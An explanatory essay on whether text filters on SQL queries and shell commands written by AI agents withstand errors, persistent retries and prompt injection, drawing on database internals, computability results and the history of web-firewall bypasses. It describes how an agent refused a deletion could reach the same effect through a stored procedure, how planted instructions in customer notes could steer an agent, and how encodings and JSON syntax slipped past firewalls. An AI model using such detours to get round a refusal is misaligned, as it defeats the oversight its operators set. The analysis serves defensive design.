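# Text filters on database queries and commands issued by AI agents: do they hold when the agent wants a blocked result?

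## How an agent's query reaches a database, and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. Some of these tools run text that the model writes, such as a database query in the language SQL or a command for an operating system's shell. A badly chosen query can destroy or disclose records, so many tools check the text before running it. The simplest check is a text filter, which accepts or refuses a query or command based only on its characters, by keyword, prefix or pattern. Text filters are easy to write and explain, but it is less clear whether they hold, because an agent can read a refusal and try a different query or command.

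To judge that, it helps to know what happens to a query between the model that writes it and the table that it changes.

### From the model to the table

A language model only produces text, and the program around it, the host, acts on that text. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the host sends the conversation to the model and the model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with certain arguments. The host checks the call against its policy, has the tool run it and appends the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result and produces its next step. An agent that works with databases may repeat this loop many times. The SQL agent in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) keeps adding and changing queries until the data seem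 sufficient to answer the user's question.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting hosts to tools. A program called an MCP server offers tools, and any compatible host can call them. The announcement of the protocol's July release reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own understanding of the task. One of its examples is a tool named `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query. The model writes the whole query as a single string. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs and implement proper access controls, but it gives no method for validating a whole SQL query.

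Suppose a small shop keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database, in a table named `orders`. Its support staff can ask an agent questions about orders, but nobody may delete rows from `orders` through the agent. A staff member asks which orders from March are still unpaid. The model writes a query that begins with `SELECT`, the SQL keyword for reading data, and puts it into a tool call.

The server may then do very little. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) walks through the code of a PostgreSQL server that Anthropic published as a reference and has since archived. The server takes the string out of the tool call, borrows an open connection to the database, starts a read-only transaction, runs the string, and returns the rows as text. The string passes through a driver, the library that a program uses to communicate with a database. Some drivers will pass on several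 statements in one string, and some tools explicitly allow this. The Cloud SQL pages of Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, for example, define the tool's input as one statement or a sequence of them. A checker therefore cannot assume that a string performs only one action.

The query reaches PostgreSQL as text. A scanner breaks it into tokens, roughly words, as PostgreSQL's *Backend Flowchart* shows, and a parser fits the tokens to the grammar of SQL to produce a parse tree, which represents the query's grammatical structure. According to PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage*, the parser uses fixed syntax rules and doesn't look anything up in the database's catalogs, the internal tables that record what exists. It therefore identifies `orders` only as a name in a position where a table name is allowed. The next step, which PostgreSQL calls transformation, looks up the names and determines which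 tables and functions they refer to.

PostgreSQL's *The Path of a Query* describes three further stages. A rewriter applies stored rules, a planner picks the plan it expects to run fastest, and an executor runs that plan to fetch the rows. One of the rewriter's jobs is to replace each view, a virtual table that stands for a query on real tables, with that query. This matters to anyone checking queries by their text, because a query can read a table whose name isn't in its text.

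### Three places for a check

The shop can enforce its rule about `orders` on the query text, on the parse tree, or when the database accesses the table.

Suppose the developers start with the text and give the tool a denylist, which lists what the tool refuses and allows everything else. Its only entry is the word "delete". A customer has written "please delete my old address" in the notes of an order, and someone asks the agent to find that order. The model writes a query that searches the notes for "delete". The filter refuses the query because it contains that word, even though running it would have changed nothing.

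Later someone asks the agent to close the books for last year. The shop's database contains a stored procedure named `close_year`, which a developer wrote years ago. A stored procedure is code that the database keeps and runs by name, and this one removes the year's completed orders, among other things. The model writes a one-line call to `close_year`. The call doesn't contain the word "delete", so the filter accepts it and the database deletes the rows. Although nobody was trying to evade the filter, this is a bypass, because an accepted query has produced the blocked effect, the change that the rule exists to prevent.

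Both errors occur because a rule of this kind matches the surface form of a command, while the effect depends on what happens when the command runs. Chen and Lin (2026) make this point in *One Goal, Many Commands*, their study of shell commands. They add that a denylist blocks only what its writers thought to list.

An allowlist specifies what the tool accepts, and the tool refuses everything else. If the developers allow only queries that begin with `SELECT`, the tool correctly accepts the search for the customer's note and refuses the call to `close_year`. This is an improvement, but a query that begins with `SELECT` can still call functions that have side effects. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a tool for its BigQuery database that accepts only `SELECT` statements and refuses stored procedures. The same page warns that a query can have side effects if it invokes remote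 functions or user-defined functions written in Python. Google labels the tool as possibly destructive and not read-only.

MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only so that a host can, for example, skip a confirmation dialogue, but such labels are not a fourth checking point. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) described every one of these labels as a hint that an untrustworthy server can falsify, and advised developers to rely on deterministic controls for guarantees.

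A check on the parse tree has more information to use than a check on characters. In the first query's tree, "delete" is quoted text inside a read, so a rule against delete statements does not block it. The second query's tree is less useful because it shows a call to `close_year` and the year, but not the procedure's code. The developers can refuse all procedure calls or keep a list of procedures they consider safe, but keeping a list requires somebody to know what each procedure does and notice when a colleague changes it. A checker outside the database also needs its own parser, which may parse the same text differently from the database's parser.

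Reading the procedure's code in advance does not always show what it will do either, because the code may use dynamic SQL, which is SQL text assembled and run while another statement executes. In PostgreSQL's procedural language, a procedure can build a command as a string and then run it, and according to the PostgreSQL manual, some kinds of command must be run this way. The text of the deletion may therefore not exist anywhere until the procedure runs. Course material from the database company Postgres Pro notes that a quick search of the source code no longer finds the commands that the code will run.

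However the query text was produced, a deletion must still reach the table, and the third check happens there. A database runs each query under a role, the account used to open the connection. A privilege is a role's permission on an object in the database. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, a new object normally belongs to the role that created it. For most kinds of object, including tables, only the owner or a superuser can do anything with it at first, and every other role needs a grant. Each grant covers a specific action, such as `SELECT` to read a table, `DELETE` to remove its rows, or `EXECUTE` to run a procedure. By default, however, PostgreSQL lets every role run a new procedure.

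If the agent's role has `SELECT` on `orders` but not `DELETE`, the search for the customer's note works and a plain deletion fails, however the model words it. The result of calling `close_year` depends on how the developer defined the procedure years ago. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE PROCEDURE*, a procedure runs by default with the privileges of the user who calls it, so the deletion inside `close_year` also fails. If the developer instead defined it to run with its owner's privileges, the rows are deleted unless an administrator has withdrawn the default permission to run the procedure. This check therefore also has a gap that somebody must close by hand, but the administrator reviews a set of grants on named objects, which does not grow with the number of ways to word a query.

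The third check also restricts an agent only as much as the database role's privileges do. Google's read-only tool for Cloud SQL runs each statement with the privileges of the logged-in database user. For users who lack the right permissions, Google Cloud's troubleshooting advice gives as an example a superuser role that supplies many of them at once. Granting that role may well fix the error, but it also removes most of the protection the third check offered.

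A person can also check the query at any of these points. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Chen and Lin describe coding agents with a third list, the ask-list, which sends anything that matches neither the denylist nor the allowlist to the user or a second model for a decision. They also cite a figure that users approve 93% of requests, and conclude that the ask-list largely turns into an allowlist. Asking less often might help. Model Context Protocol quotes the head of product at the database company Supabase, who looks forward to tools that ask the user to confirm a query that would delete data. To ask only about those queries, however, the tool must first recognise them, which again means checking the text, the parse tree or the privileges.

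### What a filter has to withstand

Whether a filter is good enough depends on what produces the queries. Three situations differ so much that evidence from one is of little use in judging a filter in another.

In the mildest case, the agent makes a mistake. Someone asks it to delete three test orders, and the model writes a deletion whose condition also matches three thousand real ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention the same risk for an assistant with shell access, which might inadvertently delete many files without any attacker involved. The model writes its query without regard to the filter, so the mistaken query usually takes an ordinary form and contains the word "delete". A filter withstands error if it catches a large share of such mistakes without refusing too much honest work, so the right measure is a rate. A crude keyword rule may do fairly well by that measure, although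 an honest mistake can also get through, as in the `close_year` example.

Filtering is harder when the agent persists. Suppose a user wants an order deleted and the filter refuses, leaving the task undone. Lian and colleagues read the source code of three hosts (the OpenAI Agents SDK, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI) and found that all three return a refusal to the model in the same form as an ordinary tool error, so the model can recognize it only from the wording. Under the MCP specification, hosts should pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is useful after a mistyped date or a brief server outage, but it also encourages further attempts after a refusal.

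How the agent should respond therefore depends on why its request failed. After a technical fault, it should look for another way. After a policy refusal, Lian and colleagues argue, it should stop pursuing the effect and tell the user. Their security goal is that once the host has denied an effect, no later call in that session may produce it by any path. In the shop example, an agent that was refused a deletion must not then empty the table through `close_year`. A filter withstands persistence if it meets this standard against an agent that means no harm but has a task to finish, a refusal to learn from, and time to try again. A filter that blocks the first query but accepts a fourth with the same effect has failed, even though its log will show a correct refusal.

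Finally, someone else may be controlling the agent. Prompt injection means putting instructions in material that a model will read, so that the model acts on them as if they came from its user. In the shop, customers write the notes, so a customer can put an instruction in one, and the agent will read it when it next looks up the order. The customer doesn't need an account on the shop's database, because the agent already has one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore class any database whose contents outsiders can modify as an insecure source of input for the model.

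In this case, Chen and Lin say, a filter should assume that the attacker can dictate the commands the agent proposes and knows the rules in full, because projects often keep their denylists in the same repository as their code. It should also assume that everything before it is untrustworthy and that the system behind it runs whatever it admits. This matches David C's advice in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. He puts the possible damage from an injected agent at the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. To withstand an attacker who steers the agent, a check must stop every query that would produce the blocked effect. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 is useful against an agent's errors but close to worthless against an attacker, who needs only one query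 to get through and has time to prepare it.

### Why parameterised queries do not settle the matter

Web developers know a similar problem as SQL injection, an attack on programs that paste a visitor's words into a query. If the shop's website builds its search by inserting the visitor's text between fixed pieces of SQL, a visitor can type text that the database treats as part of the command. The standard fix is the parameterised query. The developer writes the query once, with a placeholder for the search term, and the program sends the term separately. As David C explains, the database engine then cannot interpret the term as an instruction, whatever it contains, and this removes the underlying flaw. A visitor can search the notes for "delete" and get an answer without the site needing a rule about the word.

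Placeholders rely on a trustworthy author for the fixed part of the query. On a website, the developer writes that part and the visitor supplies only values. An agent with an `execute_sql` tool writes the fixed part too, so the query has no trusted part to protect. Placeholders are still of some use. When the agent copies a customer's name from one result into its next query, a placeholder stops an odd name from altering that query's structure. But it doesn't stop the agent from writing a query it should not write, such as a deletion with the order number passed as a parameter.

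The shop could instead stop letting the agent write queries. In the action-selector pattern, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call it, the model only picks from a set of predefined actions, such as an SQL query with placeholders it fills in. This is probably the best answer for a support desk that looks up orders by number or date, because the developers write a handful of queries, none of which removes rows, and no filter has to determine what a query would do. But this design is less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that, for a file assistant built this way, most of the work moves into designing the commands, and the assistant mostly loses the benefit of the model's loose searching. In the shop, a manager might ask a question about last spring's returns that the developers hadn't foreseen, and there would be no template for it. Datadog Security Labs describes the same conflict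 for application developers. Running arbitrary SQL from a user's input is SQL injection in a conventional program, yet agent developers often need a tool that open-ended.

No one can currently separate code from data inside the model either. A database treats instructions and values differently, but according to David C, a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He doubts that prompt injection can ever be fixed as completely as SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with its own privileges that an outsider can persuade it to use on the outsider's behalf. He recommends limiting what the system can do, with safeguards that do not themselves depend on a language model.

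A text filter on queries is a safeguard that applies the same rule every time. David C is also wary of denylists, but he means those that screen the prose a model reads, which an attacker can rephrase endlessly. SQL is narrower than English because it has a formal grammar, and a query that the database cannot parse does no harm. A rule can therefore screen queries more reliably than prose, and how much more reliably depends on what anyone can determine about a query before it runs.

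## What can be decided from the text of a query

A text filter checks the characters in a query, but the rule it is meant to enforce concerns what happens to records. For shell commands, Chen and Lin treat a deny-rule as a predicate, a function that takes a command with its arguments and returns true or false. The rule may use prefixes, wildcards or some other method, as long as it always returns a result. They define an operation as a function from states to states. A command performs an operation on a given machine if running the command takes the machine from its old state to the one the operation specifies. These definitions also work for SQL if we replace "command" with "query" and define the state as the contents of the database plus any rows the agent has received, so that disclosing data also counts as a change of state.

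In this vocabulary, a denylist blocks an operation if it refuses at least one command that performs it. It fully blocks the operation if it refuses every command on the machine that performs it, whatever the arguments. If it refuses some of these commands and accepts others, it incompletely blocks the operation, and each accepted command is a bypass. The shop's one-word denylist incompletely blocks the removal of last year's completed orders, because it refuses a plain deletion but accepts the call to `close_year`. A bypass doesn't have to exploit a flaw in any program or match the refused command in every respect, so `close_year` counts as one even though it does other things besides deleting rows.

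Chen and Lin leave out operations that a list does not block at all, since the people who wrote the list may have allowed them on purpose. They infer what those people wanted from what the list blocks, and they concede that only interviews could establish it precisely.

A filter can prevent every blocked effect by refusing all queries, so a useful filter must also accept queries that don't produce one. An exact filter would refuse a query if running it would produce a blocked effect, and accept it otherwise.

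### The same text in two states

Suppose that on Monday the procedure `close_year` copies the year's completed orders to an archive and keeps the originals. On Tuesday a developer changes it so that it also deletes the originals. The agent sends the same one-line call on both days. A text filter bases its verdict only on the text of the query, so it gives the same verdict both times. However carefully it is written, it will either wrongly block the call on Monday or wrongly allow it on Tuesday. Someone could edit the filter on Tuesday morning, but that person would be supplying information that the text lacks.

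*From Evidence to Effect* (2026), a paper on what an agent's host must know before it lets an action take effect, proves a general condition for when a checker can decide correctly. The checker can do so if and only if each request has the same right answer in all states that give the checker the same observation. A text filter observes nothing of the database, so it can decide correctly only if the right answer for a given text is the same in every database state.

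Some rules, such as a limit on the length of a query, can be decided from its text alone. Rules about a query's effects mostly can't, even when the query doesn't call a stored procedure. If a shop forbids deleting more than a hundred rows at once, the same deletion query may be acceptable in January, when its condition matches three orders, and forbidden in December, when it matches three thousand. Reads have the same problem. If a colleague adds phone numbers to a view, a query that lists everything in the view will disclose them, even though its text hasn't changed.

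PostgreSQL has had a public security case of this type. A PostgreSQL database can contain several schemas, or namespaces, and two schemas can hold objects with the same name. The server follows a search path to determine which object a query refers to. The PostgreSQL wiki's *A Guide to CVE-2018-1058* explains that one user could change the behaviour of another user's query by creating an object with the same name as one the query refers to. A filter could not have detected this from the query's text. The remedy is for administrators to configure which schemas the server searches and who may create objects in them.

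Formal accounts of SQL include this dependence on state. *Logos* (2026), a work on proving that a rewritten query is equivalent to the original, defines a query's meaning only relative to a database and the values that surrounding queries supply. Even when both are fixed, a query may have several possible results.

Parsing the query first does not help with any of this. PostgreSQL's parser doesn't consult the catalogs, so the same text always yields the same parse tree, and any check on the tree still depends only on the text. For example, the call to `close_year` yields the same tree on Monday and Tuesday.

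To do better, a checker has to read some of the database's state. It might look up the current code of `close_year` before each call. The right answer then needs to be the same only across databases that contain that code, which is a much weaker requirement. The check can still fail if the procedure builds dynamic SQL from a table of settings, because the checker then needs the contents of that table too. It can also fail if a developer changes the procedure after the check and before the call runs. *From Evidence to Effect* notes that any decision made before its effect can become invalid in the meantime because a permission or a version has changed. To avoid these failures, a checker would need all the relevant state at the moment of execution, which only the database has.

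### Rice's theorem

Even a checker that has all the information, including the query, the code of every procedure and a frozen copy of the data, may be unable to work out the answer. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) separates a lack of information from a lack of computing power. A cleverer mechanism won't help if it still cannot observe the events that matter, and a mechanism that can observe them may lack the power to determine what they imply. The example of `close_year` on Monday and Tuesday is a case of missing information, while Rice's theorem is about computing power.

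Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". His classes consist of sets whose members a program can list, and "completely recursive" roughly means decidable. It follows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. The theorem covers only behaviour, not properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a simple text search can determine.

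No checker can always determine whether a program will ever delete a row from `orders`. If one could, it could also determine whether any program that touches no tables eventually stops. For any such program, we can write a new one that runs it to the end and then deletes a row from `orders`. The new program deletes a row if and only if the original program stops, so checking for the deletion would settle whether the original stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. Hamlen and colleagues state the same equivalence for any prohibited event.

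The theorem applies to SQL only where SQL can express arbitrary programs. A basic `SELECT`, which filters and joins finite tables, always ends, so a checker with a copy of the data can run it to see what it returns. But logicians have known since 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every such query, whether it returns a row on some finite database.

`WITH RECURSIVE`, which entered the SQL standard in 1999, lets a query work repeatedly on its own earlier results. According to *Language-Integrated Recursive Queries (Full Version)* (2025), this makes SQL Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation a program can carry out. A recursive query that adds numbers or concatenates strings can keep producing new values, so an intermediate table may grow forever. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Cyclic Tag System* page shows a query in standard SQL, devised by Andrew Gierth, that repeatedly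 rewrites a string of bits using rules simple enough to fit in a small table. Systems of this kind can simulate any computer.

Restricted forms of recursion are weaker. *GQL and SQL/PGQ* (2024) attributes the full power to recursion combined with arithmetic or aggregates, and compares graph query languages with a fragment of recursive SQL that has neither. A tool could accept only queries from such a fragment. Recursion in a read hardly matters for the shop's rule about deletions, since a `SELECT` that calls no functions with side effects deletes nothing, however long it runs. Recursion makes it undecidable whether the query ends and which rows it returns, which matters for rules about disclosure. Whether anything gets deleted becomes undecidable once it depends on the outcome of such a computation, as it can when the agent writes or calls procedures with loops.

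Hamlen and colleagues point out that analysis before execution can prevent every violation of an undecidable policy if it also refuses some harmless programs. Their example is the policy that a program must eventually stop, which a checker can enforce by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that it is impossible to give an agent unrestricted use of a general-purpose language and then govern it by analysing its programs. This is right about exact verdicts on every program, but it doesn't rule out checks that refuse some harmless ones. Real databases are also finite and can cut off a query after a set time, so in principle a checker could run each query on a copy and look at the result. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves an impossibility theorem for gatekeeping agents, but also notes that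 exact evaluation is possible in restricted systems with inputs of fixed length.

Everyday filter failures have much simpler causes than Rice's theorem. `close_year` contains a deletion that any developer could find in a minute by reading the code, but the call gets through because nobody put it on the blocklist. Chen and Lin find bypasses even when they assume that the software matches its rules flawlessly. Someone who blames Rice's theorem for the `close_year` gap may conclude that it can't be fixed, when reading the procedure would have been enough to prevent it.

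### Refusing more

Making a filter stricter can make it safe. Schneider (2000) observes in *Enforceable Security Policies* that if a mechanism of the kind he studies enforces a policy, it also enforces any weaker policy that the first one implies. The extreme case is a policy that permits nothing.

The shop has many options between a one-word denylist and a tool that refuses everything. It could refuse all procedure calls, and the accountant would lose one convenient command a year. Refusing all functions would be far more disruptive, because even a query that adds up March's sales uses a function.

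*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that an exact guard on a language model's output exists only if the policy is decidable. If it isn't, every guard that blocks all forbidden outputs must also refuse infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't establish that anyone would want those outputs. A tool that offers a dozen query templates also refuses infinitely many harmless queries, and a support desk may never need any of them. How much a safe filter reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the work that people want from the agent.

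An older argument for preferring an allowlist concerns what happens after a mistake. Schneider draws on design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975, including fail-safe defaults, which means basing access on permission rather than exclusion. If an allowlist is missing an entry, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody soon complains. An omission from a denylist lets through a request that should have been refused, and in normal use this may go unnoticed. In the shop, staff would report a missing query template the same morning, but nobody would notice that the denylist omits `close_year` until the orders were gone.

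### Waiting until the effect is about to happen

A check can also run during execution. Schneider analyses execution monitors, which follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems are examples. A monitor has no information about the program's future steps or about how it would have behaved in other circumstances. Schneider proves that monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties. A safety property, such as access control, requires that some bad thing never happens, and any violation is apparent after finitely many steps.

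Determining in advance that a program will never delete from `orders` is as hard as the halting problem, but the shop can use a monitor instead. As Hamlen and colleagues explain, a monitor intervenes when the prohibited event is about to occur, so it only has to check the next step.

However, the monitor must recognise the event. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor can enforce this only if its definition of sending covers every way to send a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A monitor that looks for deletions among an agent's tool calls has the same difficulty, and `close_year` is one of the buried ways to delete. According to Ray's more recent result, which *No finite rulebook* summarises, a gate that runs before an agent's tool calls can enforce a safety policy only if it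 can recognise which sequences of calls are still acceptable.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation calls for a check on every access to every object. A filter in front of `execute_sql` checks the agent's request, but not what the procedure then does to `orders`. A privilege check in the database covers that access. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Schneider adds that the monitored program must not be able to alter the monitor. This condition fails if a coding agent can edit the file that contains its denylist.

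Schneider's monitors end a program at its first attempted violation, but an agent's host reports the refusal and lets the agent continue. Schneider finds that letting the program continue doesn't change which policies a monitor can enforce. That is reassuring if the monitor covers every way to produce the forbidden effect, but if it misses one, the agent can keep looking for it after each refusal.

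### Fifty tries at 2%

Suppose each try has a 2% chance of getting past the filter, independent of the other tries. The chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. For n tries with chance p each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 2% per try, this chance passes 50% at the 35th try and 95% at the 149th. To keep it below 1% over 50 tries, the filter could let through only about one try in 5,000.

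Real tries are not independent, so the 64% can be much too high or much too low. A text filter gives the same result for the same text every time, so repeating a refused query gains nothing, and if the filter fully blocks the effect, no number of tries will succeed. The 2% might be an average over a hundred filters, of which two have a gap that the agent finds on its first try and 98 have none. Fifty tries would then succeed in 2% of cases, the same as one try.

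But an agent can also learn from each failure. In the pipeline Chen and Lin use to search for bypasses, when the model's command fails to perform the intended operation, the model receives the error output and proposes a repair. The pipeline repairs commands that don't work, not commands that a filter has refused. But hosts return refusals to the model much as they return errors, so an agent can use refusals in the same way. The chance of success may then rise from one try to the next, in which case 64% is too low. A measured rate per try is therefore a poor guide to a whole session unless the testers let the agent continue after it fails.

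### Permitted calls that add up to a violation

A rule that checks one call at a time also doesn't limit what an agent can collect over many calls, even if it checks each call correctly. If the shop allows ten customer addresses per query, an agent can collect a thousand by running a hundred permitted queries.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a case like this with a calendar agent that had consent to disclose only a limited amount in total. With no guard, an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made no measurable difference (20 of 60). A guard that kept a running total reduced the failures to 0 of 60 and blocked none of the harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any of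 the guards, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

A running total cannot catch every violation either. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may disclose when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy slots affect what it offers. The assistant offers ten o'clock in a run where a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and eleven in a run where the same slot is a confidential interview. Each offer is fine on its own, but the difference between them is a violation because the permitted information is the same in both runs.

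Their main theorem is that a monitor that judges single runs and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this kind. The policy requires any two runs with the same purpose and the same permitted information to make the same disclosure. A single run always agrees with itself, so it complies when taken alone, and flagging it would be a false alarm. A monitor that never raises false alarms therefore flags nothing. Schneider had already noted that restrictions on the flow of information are not properties of single executions. Pandey and colleagues apply this to the permission checks that agents now run under.

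They also gave an example of the problem to nine language models acting as judges. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked an action in three. When the same models saw both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the violation every time. The theorem does not establish whether agents actually leak in this way, and in 80 test runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. The practical options are to accept false alarms, compare runs, or produce each disclosure using only the permitted information. In a database, an administrator can do the last by denying the agent's role access to the column with the reasons.

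*Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a more optimistic result on harmful combinations within one session. It proposes a gate that records which types of action the agent has already taken. If every forbidden outcome requires some particular pair of action types, and the gate prohibits at least one such pair for each outcome, then no sequence of allowed actions can produce any of those outcomes. The proof is sound, but it depends on someone listing the pairs and on the gate recognising the type of each action. If every query arrives through `execute_sql`, the gate must first determine from the query's text whether it is a read or a deletion, which is subject to the same difficulties as other text filtering.

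Similar doubts apply to least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a program should run with only the permissions its job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and it does that for an agent too. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that the principle is harder to apply to agents, because they can pass tasks to other agents and chain permissions that each look harmless. An agent may have no access to sensitive data and still have the authority to approve someone else's access. A review that checks permissions one at a time can miss this.

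None of these results gives a failure rate. An operation counts as incompletely blocked even if the list's only gap is one that no agent will ever find, and it counts the same if the list omits the most common command for the job. The rate depends on what people put on their lists and what agents try after a refusal, which can be learned only from counts of real lists and real runs. Chen and Lin made such a count for command denylists they collected from GitHub.

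## The record of injection filters in web applications

Websites had to filter text for unwanted SQL long before AI agents existed. Attackers, contest entrants and researchers have spent more than twenty years looking for ways past those filters and have published much of what they found. Their results are good evidence of how well text filters work against people trying to bypass them, although a web attacker's position differs from an agent's.

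Much of the screening happens in a web application firewall, a program that inspects each request before it reaches a website and refuses those that resemble an attack. Many firewalls use lists of patterns, mostly denylists. ModSecurity is an open-source firewall. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) maintains the Core Rule Set, a free list of patterns for ModSecurity and compatible products.

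### A classification from 2006

*A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures* (Halfond, Viegas and Orso, 2006) sorts the known attacks into seven types. An attacker may make a query's condition always true, provoke an informative error message, append a second query's results to those of the first, add a new statement, or work through stored procedures. In inference attacks, the attacker gets no data or error messages back and deduces the database's contents from whether a page changes or how long it takes to load. The last type, alternate encodings, only disguises the others.

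Halfond and colleagues then rated published defences against each type of attack by analysis, without running attacks. Of nine tools built mainly to detect attacks, none was rated as fully stopping attacks on stored procedures, and seven could not stop them at all. Only AMNESIA, SQLCheck and SQLGuard fully handled alternate encodings. Halfond and colleagues explain that these three use the database's lexer or parser, so they interpret a query as the database would.

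They were more critical of checking a visitor's input for SQL keywords and operators, which they list among the "pseudo-remedies". Such checks reject a lot of legitimate text, including the name O'Brian, because of its apostrophe. The researchers preferred to define valid input, since developers can usually specify every legal form of a field but cannot foresee every attack.

Dialect differences and dynamic SQL are not separate types in this classification, but each lay behind a large failure of the following years.

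### Encodings

A text encoding determines which bytes represent each character. Some encodings use one byte for every character, while others use two or more for some characters. Many web applications protected their queries by escaping, which means marking each quotation mark in a visitor's text so that the database treats it as part of the text instead of the end of it. Escaping changes text and a filter blocks it, but both depend on interpreting the bytes as the same characters the database does.

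PostgreSQL's *8.1.4 et. al. Security Release Technical Info* describes two flaws related to escaping that the PostgreSQL developers fixed in 2006. Escaping code often ignored the text's encoding and processed it byte by byte, while the server grouped the same bytes into characters. A quotation mark that the escaping code treated as harmless could therefore end the quoted string on the server, which then ran some of the visitor's words as SQL.

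PostgreSQL's developers decided that making escaping code and the server treat malformed text alike was unworkable, because so many applications used home-made escaping code. Instead, they changed the server to reject malformed text with an error. In several East Asian encodings, well-formed text could cause the same problem, so for those encodings the server now also rejects one common style of escaping. The developers call this a partial solution, since each application's programmers had to make the real fix. Applications that sent visitors' text as separate parameters were never vulnerable.

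The website language PHP used to escape incoming data automatically, through a feature called magic quotes. *What are Magic Quotes*, a page of the PHP manual, explains that the feature put a backslash before every quotation mark, backslash and null character. PostgreSQL's developers had found this style of escaping unsafe in some encodings. Convissor (2011), in *Request for Comments*, proposed phasing the feature out gradually. He disputed the claim that magic quotes wasn't a safety feature. He agreed that anyone relying on it was misguided, but said that some people unknowingly relied on it to escape their SQL, so switching it off by default without a warning would open security holes. PHP's developers declined his timetable and removed the feature in version 5.4. His worry applies to any filter that runs unnoticed, because programmers may stop protecting the code behind it themselves.

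Almost two decades after the first flaws, a similar one was found in PostgreSQL's own escaping functions. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) explains that these functions failed to neutralise quotation marks in text that was not validly encoded. The main risk arose when an application passed the result to psql, the program in which people type queries by hand. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) traces the flaw to a mistaken assumption that escaped text can no longer cause an injection. Because psql can also run shell commands, an attacker who exploited the flaw could also take over the machine.

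Rapid7, a security company, found the PostgreSQL flaw while studying attacks on BeyondTrust's remote-access software. *Experts discovered PostgreSQL flaw chained with BeyondTrust zeroday in targeted attacks* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the attackers had taken over BeyondTrust customers' systems, including one at the US Treasury. In every scenario Rapid7 tested, running code through BeyondTrust's flaw also required the PostgreSQL flaw. BeyondTrust's December 2024 patch blocked the attack but didn't fix the PostgreSQL flaw, which PostgreSQL fixed in February 2025.

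### Dialects

Every database product adds its own syntax to SQL, and a firewall in front of it has to be updated to parse that syntax. *{JS-ON: Security-OFF}* (2022), by the security company Claroty, reports that firewalls from Palo Alto Networks, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, F5 and Imperva could not parse SQL queries containing JSON, a common format for structured data. Most database engines had supported JSON in queries for about ten years. When an attack included JSON syntax, the firewall did not recognise it as SQL and let it through, and the database ran it.

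Claroty first bypassed Amazon's firewall, then tried the attack on the others with few or no changes. According to Industrial Cyber's *Claroty's Team82 develops generic bypass of WAF*, Claroty blamed a "lack of conformance" between databases and the products that guard them. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Warn of Exploit that Bypasses Web Application Firewalls* adds that Check Point's firewall was not affected and that Claroty considers such general bypasses uncommon.

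The five vendors added support for JSON. F5's repair consisted of new attack signatures (ArvinF, *Mitigating JSON-based SQL injection with BIG-IP ASM / Advanced WAF Attack Signatures*, 2022), and the Core Rule Set gained one more pattern in February 2023 (OWASP CRS, *A new rule to prevent SQL in JSON*, 2023). Such repairs close the reported gap but don't help with the next syntax a database adds. The ten-year delay suggests that a firewall can go a long time without a known bypass simply because nobody has looked in the right place.

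### Stored procedures

Some developers moved their queries into stored procedures to protect them from injection. Halfond and colleagues call the belief that this works a common misconception and show why with a hypothetical login example. The application calls a stored procedure with a name, a password and a PIN. A check in the application can inspect only an ordinary procedure call with three values. Inside the database, the procedure pastes those values into the text of a new query and runs it, so a hostile value becomes part of the command.

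Most of the tools they reviewed checked only the queries that the application produced. They judged that extending the tools to queries generated by the database itself would take substantial effort. Developers have to fix the procedure itself so that it treats its inputs as values, never as SQL. Databases also come with built-in procedures, some of which can reach the operating system, so an attack may be possible even if the developers wrote no vulnerable procedures.

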